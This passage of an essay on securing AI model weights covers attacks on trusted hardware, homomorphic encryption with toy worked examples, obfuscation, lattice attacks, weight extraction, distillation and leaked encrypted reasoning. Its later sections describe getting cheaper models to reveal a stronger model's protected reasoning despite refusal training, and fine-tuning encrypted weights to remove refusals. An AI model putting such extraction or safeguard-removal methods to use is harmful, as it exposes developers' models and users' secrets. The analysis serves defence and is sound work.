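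The manufacturers don't intend to fix this on existing chips. Intel (2025) said the first two attacks fell outside what its memory encryption was designed to stop, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the same about the third. Some newer Intel processors have an optional integrity check that can help against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel has told researchers that it cannot update the memory encryption itself on current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out a fix, saying that AMD's guarantee excludes physical attacks. The companies are describing their promises fairly, but buyers could easily have expected more. Even RAND's guide repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which is wrong for these systems.

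### A stolen seed

In 2026 researchers also forged AMD attestations without opening the machine. AMD's attestation keys depend on the firmware version, so that a flaw in old firmware should not compromise updated machines. Each processor contains a secret root seed. In simplified form, the processor hashes it repeatedly to make a seed for each version:

s_(i−1) = H(s_i), starting from the root seed s_255.

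Firmware version v receives only the seed s_v and derives its signing key from it. It can calculate the seeds of older versions by hashing s_v repeatedly, but calculating a newer one would require reversing the hash. An attacker who breaks version 10 should therefore be unable to sign a report as version 11.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. The seed let them forge attestation reports for every firmware version, including ones that fix known flaws, so requiring the latest firmware gives no protection. The attack requires control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which a server's operator normally has. Shen and Qin reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD published a security notice about the first part. They demonstrated the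 attack only on Milan, the first generation with this attestation system. A developer can refuse to release keys to Milan processors, but this also shuts out honest customers who own them.

Attestation also depends on signing keys that the developer never sees. Someone who stole a manufacturer's root key could issue certificates for processors that do not exist. Breaking the signature method would have a similar effect. AMD signs its reports with an elliptic-curve method, and the undisclosed weaknesses announced in December 2026 may affect some elliptic curves. If AMD's curve is affected, attackers may be able to forge reports without access to any AMD machine.

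### Who has the machine

The usual defence against forged attestations is to accept only particular processors, so that an attestation key taken from any other server is useless. Intel recommends that developers check how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and platform owners can use certificates to show which machines are theirs. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors.

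Releasing the key only to verified hardware works well in a data centre whose operator the developer trusts not to tamper with the hardware. It is much less useful on a customer's premises, where the approved processor belongs to the person it is supposed to keep out. Manufacturers exclude physical attacks because they expect the operator to protect the building, but a developer that ships a model to a customer relies on the hardware because it does not fully trust the operator. Unless the developer can also control physical access, for instance with sealed racks and inspections, the customer needs only the equipment to carry out the TEE.fail attack.

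Supporters can still reasonably call trusted hardware the practical way to protect a model on a machine its provider doesn't trust. Given the attacks, NVIDIA goes too far in saying that the model provider "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code" while customers keep their data on their own machines. But trusted hardware protects the weights much better than encrypting the file at rest, because neither an administrator nor a hacker who has broken into the operating system can simply copy them from memory. A bank that could lose its contract is also unlikely to physically tamper with its servers to extract the weights. Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the machine at all, but it is still far too slow for large models.

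In the EA Forum exchange, Aarne advised against relying on trusted hardware to stop nation states, and that advice has held up well. A state can seize servers, pressure the data centre's operator, tamper with chips before delivery or exploit unpublished flaws. RAND strongly recommends this kind of hardware for models that states might try to steal, but only with protection against physical attack, which Intel and AMD do not promise. The recommendation makes sense for a developer's own guarded data centre, where the hardware adds another barrier for an intruder who has got past the others.

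The attacks of 2025 suggest that Aarne's warning should go further. The equipment costs less than $1,000, so a company or a skilled hobbyist with the server in their own building may be able to carry out an attack that once seemed to require a state. They need to succeed only once, because the developer cannot recall weights that have left the machine.

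## Computing on weights that stay encrypted

Physical attacks on trusted hardware succeed because the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Homomorphic encryption removes that step by letting the machine compute on encrypted weights. In 2017 Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, proposed it as a way to control AI models. His tutorial *Building Safe A.I.* trains a small neural network on unencrypted data while its weights stay encrypted throughout. A developer could then train a valuable model on machines it does not trust. The network's predictions are also encrypted, so a person with the secret key can unlock the whole model or just a single prediction.

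Trask also hoped that the key would give people power over a very capable AI, which is a more ambitious aim than keeping the weights from people. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had described a "cryptographic box" of this kind in 2010. The AI runs under homomorphic encryption, so everything it computes is unreadable until someone decrypts it. Terrisse's *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* develops the idea using schemes that stay secret however much computing power an attacker has. Terrisse puts the slowdown at a factor of three at worst, but the schemes run only on quantum computers. Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons had proved in 2014 that a deterministic, fully general scheme with perfect secrecy needs exponential overhead, so a fast scheme must have some limitation, such as needing the key-holder's help during the computation. A box also doesn't make the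 AI's answers safe to read, because a harmful or manipulative answer is still harmful once decrypted.

### An encrypted weighted sum

A toy version of the encryption shows how a machine can add up weights it cannot read. All the arithmetic is modulo 10,000, which means keeping only the last four digits. The key is s = 37. To encrypt a weight w, the developer picks a random number a and a small random error e, and stores the pair (a, b), where

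b = a·s + 100·w + e (mod 10,000).

Suppose a unit in the network has the weights 3 and 2.

- For w = 3, with a = 2145 and e = 2, the pair is (2145, 9667).
- For w = 2, with a = 6802 and e = −1, the pair is (6802, 1873).

The inputs are 4 and 5, so the correct weighted sum is 4·3 + 5·2 = 22. The operator multiplies the first pair by 4 and the second by 5, then adds them:

- a = 4·2145 + 5·6802 = 42,590, which leaves 2590
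- b = 4·9667 + 5·1873 = 48,033, which leaves 8033

The operator sees only (2590, 8033). The key-holder calculates

8033 − 37·2590 = 2203 (mod 10,000)

and divides by 100, which gives 22 after rounding. The remaining 3 is the combined error, 4·2 + 5·(−1).

Without the errors, anyone who knew a few of the weights could solve the equations for s. Finding s despite the errors is called the "learning with errors" problem, or LWE, and cryptographers believe it is hard if the key is long enough. A real key has hundreds or thousands of numbers. The faster schemes use Ring-LWE, a variant in which a, b and s are polynomials, so that one pair (a, b) can hold thousands of weights.

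### Noise and nonlinear steps

The key-holder gets the right answer only while the total error stays below 50. Adding up many terms makes the error grow slowly, but multiplying two encrypted numbers makes it grow fast. Suppose the next layer multiplies the signal 22 by another weight of 3. Underneath the encryption, the signal is 2203 and the weight is 302, errors included. Their product, scaled back down, is

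302 · 2203 / 100 ≈ 6653,

which rounds to 67, although 3·22 = 66. One multiplication was enough to spoil the answer.

Real schemes use much larger numbers, so the errors start out relatively smaller, but in a deep enough network they still grow too large for correct decryption. Craig Gentry, who built the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009, solved this with a technique called bootstrapping. The developer gives the operator an encrypted copy of the key, and the operator uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same number with a smaller error, so the computation can continue. Bootstrapping is slow, and deep networks need it many times.

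The schemes most often used for neural networks offer only addition and multiplication. A network also has to compare numbers, divide them and squash signals into a fixed range, so programmers replace these steps with polynomials. For example, the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, is roughly

σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48

when x is small. At x = 1 the formula gives 0.729, very close to the true value of 0.731. At x = 4 it gives 0.167 and the true value is 0.982. A polynomial that works over a wider range needs more multiplications, and so more bootstrapping. Alternatively, the developer can design the network around functions that are easy to compute. CryptoNets, which Lauter (2021), in *Private AI*, credits as the first demonstration of neural network predictions on homomorphically encrypted data, simply squared its signals.

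### Encrypting the weights or the user's data

Most research in this area protects the user's data rather than the developer's weights. In Lauter's description, the user encrypts private data, a cloud company computes on it without decrypting it, and the user decrypts the result. A hospital could have a model examine a scan without revealing the scan to the cloud company. But the company's server usually holds the weights in readable form, so its staff can still copy the model.

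The best-known speeds for language models come from systems that encrypt the user's text but leave the weights readable. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues' NEXUS system took 37 seconds to process a short text with BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters. In December 2025, Jayashankar and colleagues reported 134 seconds for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using several GPUs. Without encryption, an ordinary GPU can run one pass through that model, enough to produce one token, in about a hundredth of a second, so encryption made it roughly ten thousand times slower.

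Encrypting the weights would slow the model down further. When only the user's text is encrypted, most of the work is multiplying ciphertexts by known weights, which is fairly fast. Some steps, such as comparing words with each other, still multiply two ciphertexts. If the weights are encrypted, the model's intermediate values are encrypted too from the first layer on, because they depend on the weights. Nearly every multiplication then involves two ciphertexts, which adds more error and requires an extra step to shrink the result.

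Encrypted weights also take far more space. In CKKS, a scheme popular for neural networks, a typical ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers in two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each. If each coefficient has 1,500 bits, the ciphertext fills about 25 megabytes, or 750 bytes for each weight. A model with 8 billion weights would grow from 16 gigabytes to 6 terabytes. Using shorter coefficients for weights that need fewer later multiplications might make the file several times smaller, but the GPUs would still have to read terabytes to produce a token.

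### The key-holder opens every answer

Homomorphically encrypted weights pass the test of equivalence against a thief for the same reason as AES-encrypted weights, provided that the underlying lattice problem is hard. Their advantage over AES is that the operator can run the model while holding only ciphertext, and cannot use any answer until the key-holder decrypts it.

The developer therefore has much the same control as it would through its own API. It can refuse a request, keep a log or immediately stop serving a customer. But this approach also has the drawbacks of an API, since a device such as a self-driving car would have to wait for the key-holder.

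Language models make this worse because they produce one token at a time. Picking each token means comparing the scores of all the possible ones, and comparisons take a lot of computation under encryption. The simplest solution is for the key-holder to decrypt the scores, choose a token and send it back. A 500-word answer has around 670 tokens, so it would take around 670 exchanges. Even at 134 seconds per token, the speed with readable weights, the user would wait about 25 hours.

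The developer itself needs little computing power, because decrypting an answer takes a tiny fraction of the work of running a model. With one small, well-guarded machine, it could serve customers from data centres it does not trust. This is not yet worthwhile. If the encrypted version needs ten thousand times as much computing, the developer would do better to buy a few servers and guard them.

The key-holder also has to be careful about what it releases. Suppose that in the toy example it sent back 2203 instead of 22. The operator already knows the pair (2590, 8033), and could write

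8033 − 2590·s = 2203 (mod 10,000).

Only ten values of s satisfy this equation, and one or two more answers would normally identify the right one. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that an attacker can recover a CKKS key this way, because the decrypted answers are approximate and still contain the error. The key-holder can prevent the attack by adding enough fresh random error to each answer before releasing it.

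### An operator who computes something else

Homomorphic encryption does not force the operator to run the agreed program. The operator has all the encrypted weights, and an encrypted weight looks just like an encrypted answer. In the toy example, a dishonest operator could send the key-holder the pair (2145, 9667) as the answer to a query. The key-holder would decrypt it and return 3, the first weight.

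The speed of this theft depends on how much the key-holder returns. If it returns all the numbers in a ciphertext, each false answer reveals 32,768 weights, and the operator needs about 244,000 answers to copy a model with 8 billion. If it returns only the chosen token, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, each answer carries at most 17 bits, and copying the weights at four bits each would take about 1.9 billion tokens. Returning as little as possible therefore helps defend against the theft, much as limiting the traffic out of a developer's network does. But the key-holder is unlikely to notice the theft by reading the answers, because the operator could compute a sensible reply and hide a few bits of the weights in its choice of words.

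The operator could also alter the model. Trask's method trains encrypted weights on unencrypted data, so the operator can fine-tune the model without the key, for instance to remove its refusals. The fine-tuned weights are still encrypted, so the operator can't read their outputs without the key. But if the key-holder decrypts those outputs, it is serving a model it never approved.

To rule out both attacks, the key-holder needs proof of what the operator computed. The developer can publish a hash of the encrypted weights, and the operator can attach to each answer a proof that it came from running the agreed program on those weights and the user's query. Such proofs can be short and quick to check, even for a long computation, but they are slow to produce. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. That run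 used ordinary arithmetic, and a proof for the homomorphic version would have to cover thousands of times as many operations.

The key-holder can check the operator with less computation by repeating a random sample of the computations. The same program run on the same ciphertexts always gives the same result, so any difference exposes the operator. If the key-holder repeats 1% of the computations, an operator who cheats 100 times has about a 63% chance of being caught, and one who needs 244,000 false answers would almost certainly be caught. But the operator could probably get away with a single false answer, which might be enough to leak something short and valuable. The operator could also run the program on trusted hardware that attests to which program ran, although a developer satisfied with that guarantee could run the plaintext model there far more quickly.

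If the proofs are sound and decryption is handled carefully, controlling the key protects the model from the operator as effectively as guarding the weights would. The operator can do no more than a customer who queries the developer's own service. This guarantee is stronger than that of trusted hardware because it holds even if the operator takes the machine apart, but encrypted computation is currently too slow for most developers to use for a language model.

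### Hiding a program from the person who runs it

If the program could decrypt its own answers, nobody else would have to. The key would then have to be inside the program, hidden from whoever runs it. Cryptographers call this obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but its inner workings stay secret.

The ideal version is a "virtual black box", a program that reveals no more to its owner than they could learn by querying it. Let C be the original program and O(C) the obfuscated one. For every efficient attacker A who holds O(C), there must be an efficient program S that can only send queries to C and does almost equally well:

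|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| is negligibly small.

In terms of the test of equivalence, P(O(C), B) would be about the same as P(query access, B).

Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses two long random strings, α and β, and two programs:

- C(x) returns β if x = α, and 0 otherwise.
- D(p) takes another program p as its input. It returns 1 if p(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

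Someone who can only query these programs will almost certainly see only zeros, because they cannot guess α or write a program that makes D return 1. They therefore cannot tell C from a program that always returns 0. Someone who has working code for C can tell the difference by giving that code to D, which then returns 1. This works however thoroughly the code is scrambled, since D only runs it. The full proof combines C and D into one program, and uses encryption to handle the difficulty that this program is too long to be its own input.

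These programs are contrived, and the theorem does not show that any particular language model is impossible to obfuscate. But it does mean that no general method works for every program, so a developer would need a specific reason to believe that its own model can be hidden.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which one an obfuscated program came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to achieve this under assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. This does not directly guarantee that the weights stay hidden, because if every program of similar size that behaves like the model reveals the model's weights, the obfuscated one does too. Goldwasser and Rothblum had shown in 2007 that this kind of obfuscation hides at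 least as much as any other program of similar size with the same behaviour, but nobody knows how much that is for a neural network.

Indistinguishability obfuscation could in theory make a lock with a proof of security. Let M be the model, and let G be a function that stretches a password of k bits into 2k bits that look random. The developer obfuscates the program

F(x, p) = M(x) if G(p) = h, and a refusal otherwise,

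where h is the value of G for the correct password. A thief cannot tell h from a random string of 2k bits. Almost all such strings match no password at all, and with one of those in place of h, the program would refuse everything. It would then behave exactly like a program of the same length with no model in it, and obfuscation makes the two look alike. So the thief learns nothing about M. None of the locks that alter a model's weights or inputs has a proof like this. But AES already stops a thief who lacks the key, and known methods of obfuscation are far too slow for a neural network. A customer who has the password gets a working program, and against that customer the developer again has only the weaker guarantee.

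Even a perfect virtual black box cannot protect what queries reveal. Obfuscating the withheld layer y = Wx, for instance, would be pointless because a user can work out W from the layer's outputs. Someone who holds an obfuscated model can also query it as often as they like, and the developer cannot count or stop the queries. If someone can copy a model from its outputs, they can do so more easily with an obfuscated version than through the developer's service.

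### The lattice results of November 2026

LWE belongs to lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and breaking LWE amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given position. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published several results about lattices that its AI had found, including a new quantum attack.

The attack concerns structured lattices, which Ring-LWE also uses. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, it covers some versions of Ring-LWE and of the related Module-LWE. Its running time is roughly

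n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the degree of the polynomials, k is the rank, which is the number of polynomial components in the lattice, and poly(k) is some fixed power of k. If k stays the same, the time grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had believed possible. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 32,768 to 65,536 would raise n^(log n) from 2^225 to 2^256. An attack whose cost is exponential in n would have had its cost squared.

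Homomorphic encryption uses the kind of lattice that the attack exploits. CKKS and the other leading schemes based on Ring-LWE normally use power-of-two cyclotomic rings, in which n is a power of two and programs reduce every polynomial modulo x^n + 1. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack applies to these rings when n is extremely large. Homomorphic encryption often uses an n between 8,192 and 65,536, to leave room for errors that grow during computation, while the US post-quantum standards use 256, 512 or 1,024.

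CIRG also points out that the attack's speed-up comes from increasing n, whereas the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing k and keeping n at 256. Homomorphic schemes usually increase n and keep k as small as possible. If the attack becomes practical, it may therefore threaten homomorphic encryption before it threatens the standards.

The attack is far from practical yet. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the running times as longer than the life of the galaxy. Neither figure is for homomorphic encryption. A very rough extrapolation assumes that the attack needs 2^(c·(log₂ n)²) operations and ignores the effect of k. If it needs 2^1000 operations at n = 256, then c is about 15.6, and the same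 c gives 2^4000 at n = 65,536. Designers of homomorphic schemes typically aim for attacks to need 2^128 operations, which is already out of reach.

The real figure could be much lower, because homomorphic schemes have a smaller k. They also use a far larger modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around (10,000 in the toy example). Ryan notes that the sizes of the modulus and the errors strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. The attack applies to the lattice problem behind homomorphic encryption, but there is no sign that it threatens the parameters in use. Developers would need a separate estimate of their security margin.

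Before the paper appeared, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", but stressed that the attack was impractical. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Tsai quotes a later update in which Aaronson says the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the extra computing resources the attack needs at higher rank. This is more reassuring for ML-KEM than for homomorphic encryption, whose rank is already low.

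NIST's confidence in its post-quantum standards is also less relevant here, because the standards do not include a homomorphic scheme. NIST also called on cryptographers to urgently revisit their projections because of what AI can now do. Goldwasser argues that the quantum attack would need "computational resources of astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer but also a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption. CIRG reached the same view about the standards, though it expects the attack to improve soon.

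In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain logic problems always take exponential time in the worst case. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, uses this result to derive an attack on Ring-LWE that runs on ordinary computers. The main case has a key of zeros and ones and a modulus that is a power of two, as in common versions of TFHE, another widely used homomorphic scheme. But the attack would overtake existing ones only at astronomical sizes. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the underlying algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

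If structured lattices fail, developers can fall back on unstructured ones. Anthropic found no better attack on these, and CIRG says that some of its other results strengthen the case for them. Homomorphic schemes based on plain LWE already exist, but they can't pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext efficiently, so they would make a very slow method slower. CIRG also encourages hybrids. These work well for sending a key, but there is no practical way to run a neural network on weights encrypted under two unrelated schemes at once.

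Switching encryption schemes would not protect encrypted weights that other people already hold. But the new attack needs a large quantum computer, and most models will probably have lost their value before anyone builds one.

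## Copying a model through its answers

Trusted hardware and ordinary APIs both hide a model's weights from customers, but customers have to receive its answers in plaintext for the model to be useful. Those answers carry information about the weights because they depend on them.

A customer can try to work out a model's weights from its answers, which would give them the developer's own model. This has succeeded with small networks and with single layers of large ones. A customer can also train a different model to give similar answers. The new model's weights will look nothing like the original's, but it may do much of the same work. Copying abilities this way works on the largest models, and US agencies accuse six companies of doing it on an industrial scale.

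### Working out the weights

The easiest networks to attack use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit applies the fixed function g(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As one input slowly changes, the network's output follows a straight line until a unit switches on or off. The line bends at that point, which reveals the unit to the attacker.

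Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one of its units contributes

2 · max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 6)

to the output. An attacker who can't see this formula holds x₂ at 0, increases x₁, and notices a bend at x₁ = 2. Past the bend, the slope in the x₁ direction is greater by 6 and the slope in the x₂ direction by 2, so the unit's weights must be in the ratio 6 to 2. If the attacker takes them to be 6 and 2, the constant has to be −12 to make the sum zero at the bend. The attacker writes down

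max(0, 6x₁ + 2x₂ − 12).

These are not the original numbers, but they give the same output for every input, so the copy is just as useful.

It is harder to tell which side of the bend the unit is active on. A unit with all its signs reversed produces the same change in slope, so a layer of 256 units has 2^256 possible sign combinations. After working out the first layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and look for bends that come from the second.

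In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used this method to copy a digit-recognising network with about 100,000 weights. They needed about 3 million queries, and their copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 2^−25. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) avoided searching through the sign combinations. Their method took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units. But it assumed that the attacker knew the size of each weight, and existing attacks could barely recover those sizes beyond the third layer. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reported recovering all eight layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10, with each layer matching on at least 95% of the input space.

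These attacks need exact numerical outputs, but a model can still be copied when the developer returns only the name of the winning class. In 2025 Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues used class names alone to recover nearly a million weights from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 units in four hidden layers. Hiding the scores does force an attacker to make more queries. Each answer is one of ten class names, which carries at most 3.3 bits, so determining a million weights to 32 bits each takes at least 9.6 million queries.

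Size is only one reason language models are harder to attack this way. The attacker needs to change the inputs by tiny amounts, but users of a language model send whole tokens. Most language models also use smooth functions, which lack the sharp bends the attacker needs to find.

Researchers have still recovered one layer of commercial language models. The last layer turns an internal signal h, a list of d numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

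z = Wh,

where the table W has one row per token. With 50,000 tokens there are 50,000 scores, but they all come from the same d numbers. However many prompts the attacker sends, at most d of the resulting lists of scores can be independent of each other, and counting the independent ones reveals d. The lists also span the same space as the columns of W, so the attacker learns W except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

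In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for less than $20. They found that the hidden dimension, d, was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found d for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its entire last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The attack relied on numerical information about the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and it did not recover any earlier layers.

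Even a perfect method would need an enormous number of text answers to recover all the weights of a large model. Each token carries at most 17 bits, so 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would provide at most 34 gigabytes of information, while a trillion weights at half a byte each fill 500 gigabytes. Someone who only wants the model's abilities needs much less information, because any weights that produce good answers are enough.

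### Training another model on the answers

For distillation, the copier starts with a model of their own, called the student. They send prompts to the original model, the teacher, and record the answers. If x is a prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, they then fine-tune the student to reduce

−Σ_t log f(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)),

where f is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a copier can target particular skills through the choice and number of prompts. A copier can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, and use reinforcement learning to reward the best ones.

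Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the three leading US companies consider this a breach of their terms of service, and so of a contract. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) also warns that copying a model's core abilities does not necessarily copy its safety measures.

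In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They mainly targeted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and using software tools. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

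The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, no more than a busy honest customer might make, so limits on individual accounts are a weak defence. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and traced some accounts to particular researchers.

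In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

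Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so Moonshot could have copied from it without an account. Anthropic's independent reports of three of the campaigns are evidence that they took place, but these problems make the advisory a poor guide to how much distillation contributed to each model.

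### How much ability a copy gains

The test of equivalence suggests measuring how much a copier learned from a model's answers by comparing a student model trained on them with one trained on the same budget without them. The number of exchanges does not show this. Real campaigns rarely allow the comparison, but some published experiments come close.

In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. After long reinforcement learning without a teacher, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, it scored 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%. A competitor would usually do less well, because DeepSeek owned R1 and had its full reasoning.

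Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples to train their model s1. They fine-tuned a similar Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen problems with reasoning from a Gemini model, and its score on the same contest rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The contest has only 30 questions, so this was a rise from 8 correct answers to 15. The Qwen model must already have had much of the ability, as did the password-locked models that a single worked solution could unlock.

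Older research supports the sceptics. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) describes open models trained on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the copies hardly improved on tests of skills that the collected answers did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not much of its knowledge. Someone who judges a copy by reading a few of its answers can therefore overestimate its abilities.

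The two findings are compatible because the successful copies were trained for a narrow range of problems, and the students saw the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Copying everything a model can do would require prompts that cover all its abilities and a student capable of learning them.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter essay on Anthropic's accusations, focuses on the size of the benefit. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of it. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are fewer than the 800,000 examples in its own experiment, but 150 times as many as s1 used. Their value depends on what DeepSeek asked, how well it filtered the answers, and what its models could already do. Interconnects' later essay *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry-standard technique and says that using closed services for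 it is a grey area. Its author has worked on the open Olmo models, which learned from a mix of open and closed models. NVIDIA's Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese models.

The newest experiments concern the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, also called its chain of thought. Most companies now show customers only a summary of it. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic trained student models on records of Claude Opus 4.8's work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, a student scored 80.4% after training on the full reasoning and 71.8% after training on summaries.

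OpenAI did a similar experiment on cybersecurity with a teacher in about the same class as GPT-6 Astra. It trained the students on programming and defensive security tasks, first by fine-tuning and then with a little reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) gives the scores. The reasoning limit in the table is how much the student could write before answering, in weighted tokens.

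| Test | Stage of training | Reasoning limit | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Fine-tuning only | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Fine-tuning only | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
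| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full reasoning helped most when the student could reason at length. Under a tight limit, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because it had learned to be brief. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning limits how much dangerous skill a copier can transfer, even if the copier collected that reasoning from harmless work. This seems only partly right, because a student trained on summaries still reached 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro. The published comparison measures how much a copier loses when the company hides the reasoning. It doesn't include a student that never saw the teacher's work, so it can't show how much a copier still gains from the answers that remain.

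Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to guess a teacher's hidden reasoning from its answers and summaries. They tried this with GPT-5.4 mini and 10,000 prompts. Their student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 76.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems after learning from the guessed reasoning, and 68.4% after learning from answers alone. They did not report the student's score before this training, but Qwen's developers had reported 75.5% on the larger collection from which the 500 problems come. The testing conditions probably differed, but learning from the guessed reasoning may have added almost nothing to this student, and learning from answers alone may have made it worse.

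### Encrypted reasoning that a weaker model could read

Companies that hide a model's reasoning must still give the model its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Storing it for every customer costs money, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI instead encrypted it and sent the ciphertext to the customer, whose software returned it with the next message. The company then decrypted it for the model. Customers held the ciphertext while the company held the key, much as in the schemes that protect weights.

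*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed in August how customers could get the reasoning anyway. In May the cryptographer Matthew Green had found that the encrypted blocks also worked outside the conversation that produced them. According to Green, the companies did not acknowledge that this had any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues found that a block from one customer's conversation worked in another customer's, and often with a different model. This suggests that each company used a single key for all its customers' blocks.

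The companies had trained their best models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but had protected some cheaper models less well. The researchers found that a cheaper model, given a block of a stronger model's encrypted reasoning, could be induced to write out the contents. They did not have to break the encryption or persuade the stronger model to reveal its reasoning. The attack worked on models from all three companies, though OpenAI's models were the most resistant and Claude Fable 5's reasoning did not work with any other Claude model.

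Nobody outside the companies has the original reasoning, so the researchers could not check the copies word for word. Instead they compared the length of the recovered text with the token counts that the companies report for billing. On 120 competitive programming problems, the two were usually about the same. A matching length does not rule out errors or invented passages. Stronger evidence came from details in the recovered text, such as passwords, that were missing from the visible conversation and that a model could hardly have guessed.

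The researchers found many such details because programmers often publish records of their work with AI systems, including the encrypted blocks. They collected 6,708 published sessions and recovered the reasoning from 315,320 blocks. About 0.3% of the blocks, spread over 4.9% of the sessions, contained private information. Sessions from real users, rather than benchmark runs, yielded 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Some of the secrets came from users who had asked a model to clean a record before they published it. The model had listed what it needed to remove in its reasoning, which the users could not see.

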